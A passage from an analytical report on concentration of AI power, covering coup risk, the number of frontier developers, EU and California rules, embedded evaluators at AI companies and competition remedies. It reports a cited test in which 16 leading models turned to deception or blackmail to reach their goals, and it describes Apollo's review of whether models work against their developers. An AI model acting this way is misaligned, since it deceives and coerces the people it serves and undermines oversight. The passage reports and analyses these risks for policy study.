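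Competition is another obstacle. Rival developers have been close enough for the lead in public models to change hands 17 times, so plotters with a few months' advantage would face opponents with nearly equal AI. But rivals can help only if they discover the plot and let the government use their models. A lead of a few months would also matter more if research sped up a great deal. Competition also pushes each developer to replace slow human checks with faster AI work, which could leave fewer people inside each company who could object.

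### Which premise matters most

One can test the argument by dropping one premise at a time.

Concentration among AI developers makes a coup by a company more likely, but a government could carry out a coup without it. Even if hundreds of similar firms supplied AI, a head of state could buy obedient systems from one of them and dismiss the officials who refuse illegal orders.

If everyone knew what the best AI systems could do, it would help others stop a plot to seize power in its early stages. Once a ruler had an obedient automated army, however, public knowledge of it might only make people more afraid to resist.

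If AI remains an assistant, and armies, ministries and companies still need most of their people, those people can refuse to cooperate, however few developers there are and however secret their models. The argument that control could pass to a few people therefore depends mainly on AI replacing people, including in jobs that involve force. There is good evidence of replacement in programming and some in AI research, but hardly any in policing, government or military command.

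Replacing people with AI systems would give a few people control only if the systems obeyed them. Stix and colleagues note that developers could train AI workers not to strike. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and an army of such systems might be harder to misuse than a human one. Much would then depend on who could retrain the systems and whether anyone else would notice.

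Neither a plotter nor a government that wanted AI to protect its constitution could safely rely on current models. Delaney and Acharya cite an Anthropic test of 16 leading models, all of which resorted to deception or even blackmail when it helped them achieve their goals.

There is good evidence that a few companies lead the field, that they use strong models before the public can, and that these models already do a large part of their technical work. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI, making AI dependably obedient and defeating a modern state are all still hypothetical. The proposed mechanisms are plausible, but there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate a probability. In the near term, heavy dependence on a developer's AI is more likely than any of these, and it would give the developer considerable political influence without a coup.

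### Whether a few developers are safer than many

Some people who worry about AI still prefer having only a few frontier developers. Governments can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred. Each additional developer might also lose a dangerous model to thieves, or release one that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Konwinski accepts that these dangers are real and understands why they lead people to favour centralised access.

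He rejects that conclusion because he thinks safety comes from correcting errors. Medicine and aviation became safer when many people could examine failures and challenge accepted practice, and secrecy prevents this. He also points to the internet, which grew out of open protocols that anyone could build on without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that policies that try to keep AI in a few hands create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

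The two sides worry about different dangers, and the number of developers affects each danger differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster by losing or releasing a dangerous model. Each also has a 1% chance of trying to seize power, and each rival has a 50% chance of stopping that attempt.

| Number of developers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
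|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one disaster | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Chance of a successful seizure of power | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Two developers are no safer than one against a seizure of power, because the second might stop the first but might also try to seize power itself. The chance of a seizure falls quickly as the number of developers rises beyond two. A single developer is the safest choice in the table if a disaster and a seizure of power are equally bad, but five developers are the safest if a seizure is ten times as bad as a disaster, perhaps because it would be permanent.

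The example assumes that rivals act independently, which is doubtful when they rent from the same cloud companies and answer to the same government. It also leaves out oversight. An effective regulator could reduce both risks with only a few companies to watch, but a corrupt government would also control those few companies more easily.

More people could also examine frontier models without more companies training them. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could use state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale compute. He concedes that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest developers. It could provide independent criticism and perhaps new methods, but it would have little power to stop a developer or government that chose to ignore them.

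## What laws and proposed rules do about it

No law deals with the feedback loop as a whole. The EU has rules for models trained with a lot of compute and for services with many users. A California law covers models that developers use internally. Competition authorities examine the deals between developers and their suppliers. Much of the rest depends on voluntary promises.

### What systemic risk means in EU law

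The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the official text, defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

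In finance, systemic risk comes from the connections between banks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures brought down other banks. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of a single model, so it is poorly suited to cases where several ordinary models make the same mistake, such as rejecting the same job applicants.

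In practice the Act relies mainly on compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have reached it in about four hours. The threshold should therefore cover any new frontier model, along with many well behind the frontier.

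A compute threshold may exclude a small model built deep into critical infrastructure while covering a large model that hardly anyone uses, as Hacker and colleagues point out. The threshold also becomes easier to avoid as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.5-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take only 1.6 × 10²⁴ in two years.

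Hacker and colleagues mainly object to tying systemic risk to "the most advanced" models. Older image generators have produced sexualised fakes of real people, and ageing AI systems in banks have caused repeated failures. A model could also stop counting as systemically risky when a rival releases a better one, even if just as many people still depend on it.

A simple threshold lets developers tell in advance whether they will cross it, and it spares small companies the cost of complying. Hacker and colleagues accept these advantages, but want the law to decide separately which models are risky and which developers have extra duties.

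The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of business users and end users, the training data, and the model's autonomy and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. The Commission can therefore take a model's reach into account. But Hacker and colleagues think the definition of systemic risk still limits designation to the most advanced models, so a popular but less advanced model might not be covered.

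### ChatGPT as a search engine

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act are triggered by user numbers rather than compute. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first chatbot with this status. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

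From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and users' wellbeing. It will also have to pay for a yearly outside audit and publish an archive of its advertisements. If it breaks the rules, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

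It is unclear how far these duties extend beyond search. Many conversations with ChatGPT never involve a web search, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable.

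The most useful change may be access for independent researchers. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, and others can use whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit using the same right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Similar requests to OpenAI could produce better evidence on how a popular chatbot influences its users' opinions.

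The DSA's threshold counts users, so it can miss developers whose models affect many people through few customers. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI but has disclosed 40 million customers worldwide, fewer than the DSA requires in the EU alone. A bank that uses Claude to process millions of loan applications might count as one customer, although the model affects every applicant. Using both compute and user thresholds covers more developers than using either alone, but neither measures how much harm a model's failure would cause.

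The AI Act and the DSA also overlap. Hacker and colleagues note that when a model is part of a service designated under the DSA, the AI Act presumes that the model's developer has met the corresponding duties, unless the model poses significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. They want regulators to assess the model and the service together, because a platform can spread a model's mistake to millions of people.

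### Before a model reaches the market

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

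SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers. But the state doesn't have to approve a developer's framework, and the public can't demand to see the summaries. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also doesn't require developers to publish how much AI is speeding up their research, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic.

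The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Those that sign and follow it benefit from a presumption that they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The code names four systemic risks that they must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

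Signatories to the code agree to assess these risks during development as well as before release, but their full report on a model is due only when they place it on the market. The AI Act itself has a larger gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer in San Francisco could therefore argue that it has no obligations under the Act for a model it uses internally for a year to help design a successor.

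The exclusion may not cover every internal use. The definitions in the European Commission's text also include supplying an AI system for a company's "own use in the Union". If a developer's staff in Dublin used an unreleased coding agent, regulators might be able to argue that the rules for AI systems apply. It is less clear whether the duties for the model inside the agent would also apply, or whether European regulators would learn that staff were using it.

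Rules that take effect when a model is released give developers another reason to delay release. A developer that keeps its best model internal avoids some legal duties as well as the risk of distillation. Applying the rules to internal use would remove this incentive, but inspectors would need access to some of the industry's most valuable commercial secrets.

### Evaluators inside the developers

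Developers have offered to fill part of this gap. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside frontier developers with roughly an employee's access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess.

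METR is more independent because it takes no payment from developers. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get company hardware, office space, and system access broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

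So far METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

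These terms are much better than those for METR's November report, which was heavily redacted. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish described that report as separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment. Anthropic should now find it harder to hide evidence about what is speeding up its research, though some of that evidence might still count as architecture. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a good test of this.

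OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

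Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because access depends on what each evaluation needs. This criticism is fair, because an evaluator who has to request each file mostly finds what it was already looking for, and can miss unexpected problems that it might come across with an employee's access.

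Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't remove them. METR can only publish what it finds. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed in September also commits them to outside auditors, but it too is voluntary.

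### Competition authorities and the partnerships

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, some rights of consultation or control, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and talent, and for the developers in the partnerships to switch clouds. The study didn't require any company to change its contracts.

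The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships as possible mergers and stopped none of them. It decided in 2024 that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was outside its powers because Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small. It also found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

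These decisions may have been correct under merger law, but they show that it is poorly suited to a fast-growing supplier. When the CMA assessed Amazon's deal, Anthropic had hardly any revenue compared with the $17 billion it earned in one quarter of 2026. Merger law also depends on whether one company controls another, but a cloud company can influence a developer by deciding when to supply its next chips. The CMA can address this more directly through its powers over firms with lasting market power. In July 2025, its inquiry into cloud services recommended that it consider using those powers on Amazon and Microsoft.

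Cases about Google Search deal more directly with user data. In September 2025 a US court ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. It also barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app. In July 2026 the European Commission issued a binding decision on sharing Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms. According to Search Engine Journal, chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet the law's definition of a search engine.

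A remedy meant to help weaker search engines might therefore also give Google's data to OpenAI, which already has a very large audience. That would make Google's lead in data less valuable but wouldn't necessarily help smaller AI developers catch up with OpenAI. The DMA could eventually restrict OpenAI too. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is no longer far-fetched that the Commission will designate ChatGPT as a "gatekeeper", if OpenAI meets the law's separate tests.

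### Which cycle each remedy would weaken

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identifies four points where large technology companies can hold back rivals: compute, data, access to models, and distribution of products. It sets three goals for US policy: more competition among compute providers, fairer conditions for companies that build models and applications, and open distribution channels. The table compares remedies that would serve these goals.

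| Remedy | Cycle it would weaken | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| More competition among cloud companies | Revenue: large clouds would have less power over developers | Cheaper compute also helps the leaders |
| Public compute for researchers | Revenue: some research would need no commercial backer | Too expensive at frontier scale |
| Sharing usage data with rivals | Data: a large audience would be a smaller advantage | Privacy, and less reason to collect good data |
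| Data portability, so that users can take their chat history with them | Data: users would lose less by leaving | Stolen accounts would expose more |
| Interoperability, so that software works with any model | Revenue: customers could switch more easily | Customers may all move to the best model |
| Fair access to models for competing products | Revenue and research: rivals could buy the leader's help | Makes distillation easier |

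Public compute would be most useful for work below the frontier, such as university research and checking developers' claims. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though the cluster depends on state funding. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 billion would pay for about 57,000 of them for a year, or around 3% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Those chips could train a model at the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about five days, but they wouldn't be enough to produce a competitor to OpenAI.

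Requiring fair access to models would do more to help companies that build products, but a developer that had to sell its best model to everyone on equal terms might use it only internally. The rule would then also have to require release, which safety rules sometimes need to prevent.

Corrigan describes a precedent for opening up a dominant company's inventions, a 1956 antitrust settlement that required the American telephone monopoly AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. AT&T had also kept some inventions off the market, including the answering machine, because it feared they would harm its business.

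The parallel with unreleased AI models is useful but limited. Releasing a model can carry risks that releasing an answering machine didn't, such as helping someone break into a power company. AT&T's monopoly profits also paid for much of the research at Bell Labs, so an earlier break-up might have left fewer patents to share. Corrigan himself cites research suggesting that competition increases innovation only up to a point, because firms with thin profits can't afford risky research and expect rivals to copy the results.

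### Slowing development without protecting the leaders

Competition policy and safety policy often conflict. Corrigan argues that an industry where a few companies build nearly identical models is fragile and easily surprised, as US companies were by DeepSeek. In his view, more developers trying more approaches would make the country both safer and richer. But each extra developer at the frontier brings risks of theft and careless release, and gives the others another reason to hurry.

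A government could slow AI development through licensing, which would require a developer to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. But proving this may cost a small developer almost as much as a large one. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would equal about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Incumbents may also help write the tests, and could favour methods that only they can afford.

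Revenue thresholds like the one in SB 53 reduce this problem, but they let a small company with a dangerous model avoid the strictest duties. A government could also pay for small developers' safety tests, which would protect competition without lowering safety standards.

A slowdown agreed among developers raises an antitrust problem. US law restricts agreements between competitors to limit competition, and good intentions are not a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. An agreement to delay better AI models could look similar, even if it was meant to prevent a disaster.

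Developers can reduce the legal risk by acting separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when each invited evaluators in. They can also usually share safety information, as long as they don't use it to coordinate prices or release dates. A binding slowdown is legally safer if a government orders it or grants an exemption. The US Defense Production Act already lets officials approve certain voluntary agreements between companies, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Government approval would make the agreement lawful, but not necessarily fair to competitors.

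The effect on competition also depends on whether a rule temporarily caps models' capability, which helps the leader's rivals, or limits how fast developers can improve them, which protects the leader. For example, a leader might be 20 points ahead of its rival on Epoch AI's index, with both improving by 15 points a year. If a government capped models at the leader's present level, the rival would catch up in 16 months. If it instead limited every developer to 5 points a year, the rival would need four years to reach the leader's present level and would still be 20 points behind.

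A cap would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to measure models that nobody outside the company can use. The leader would also have the strongest reason to resist the cap or hide a better model. Even a well-enforced cap wouldn't stop the revenue cycle. A leader with more customers could buy chips while the cap was in force and pull ahead again once it ended, unless the rules also limited how developers could use that compute.
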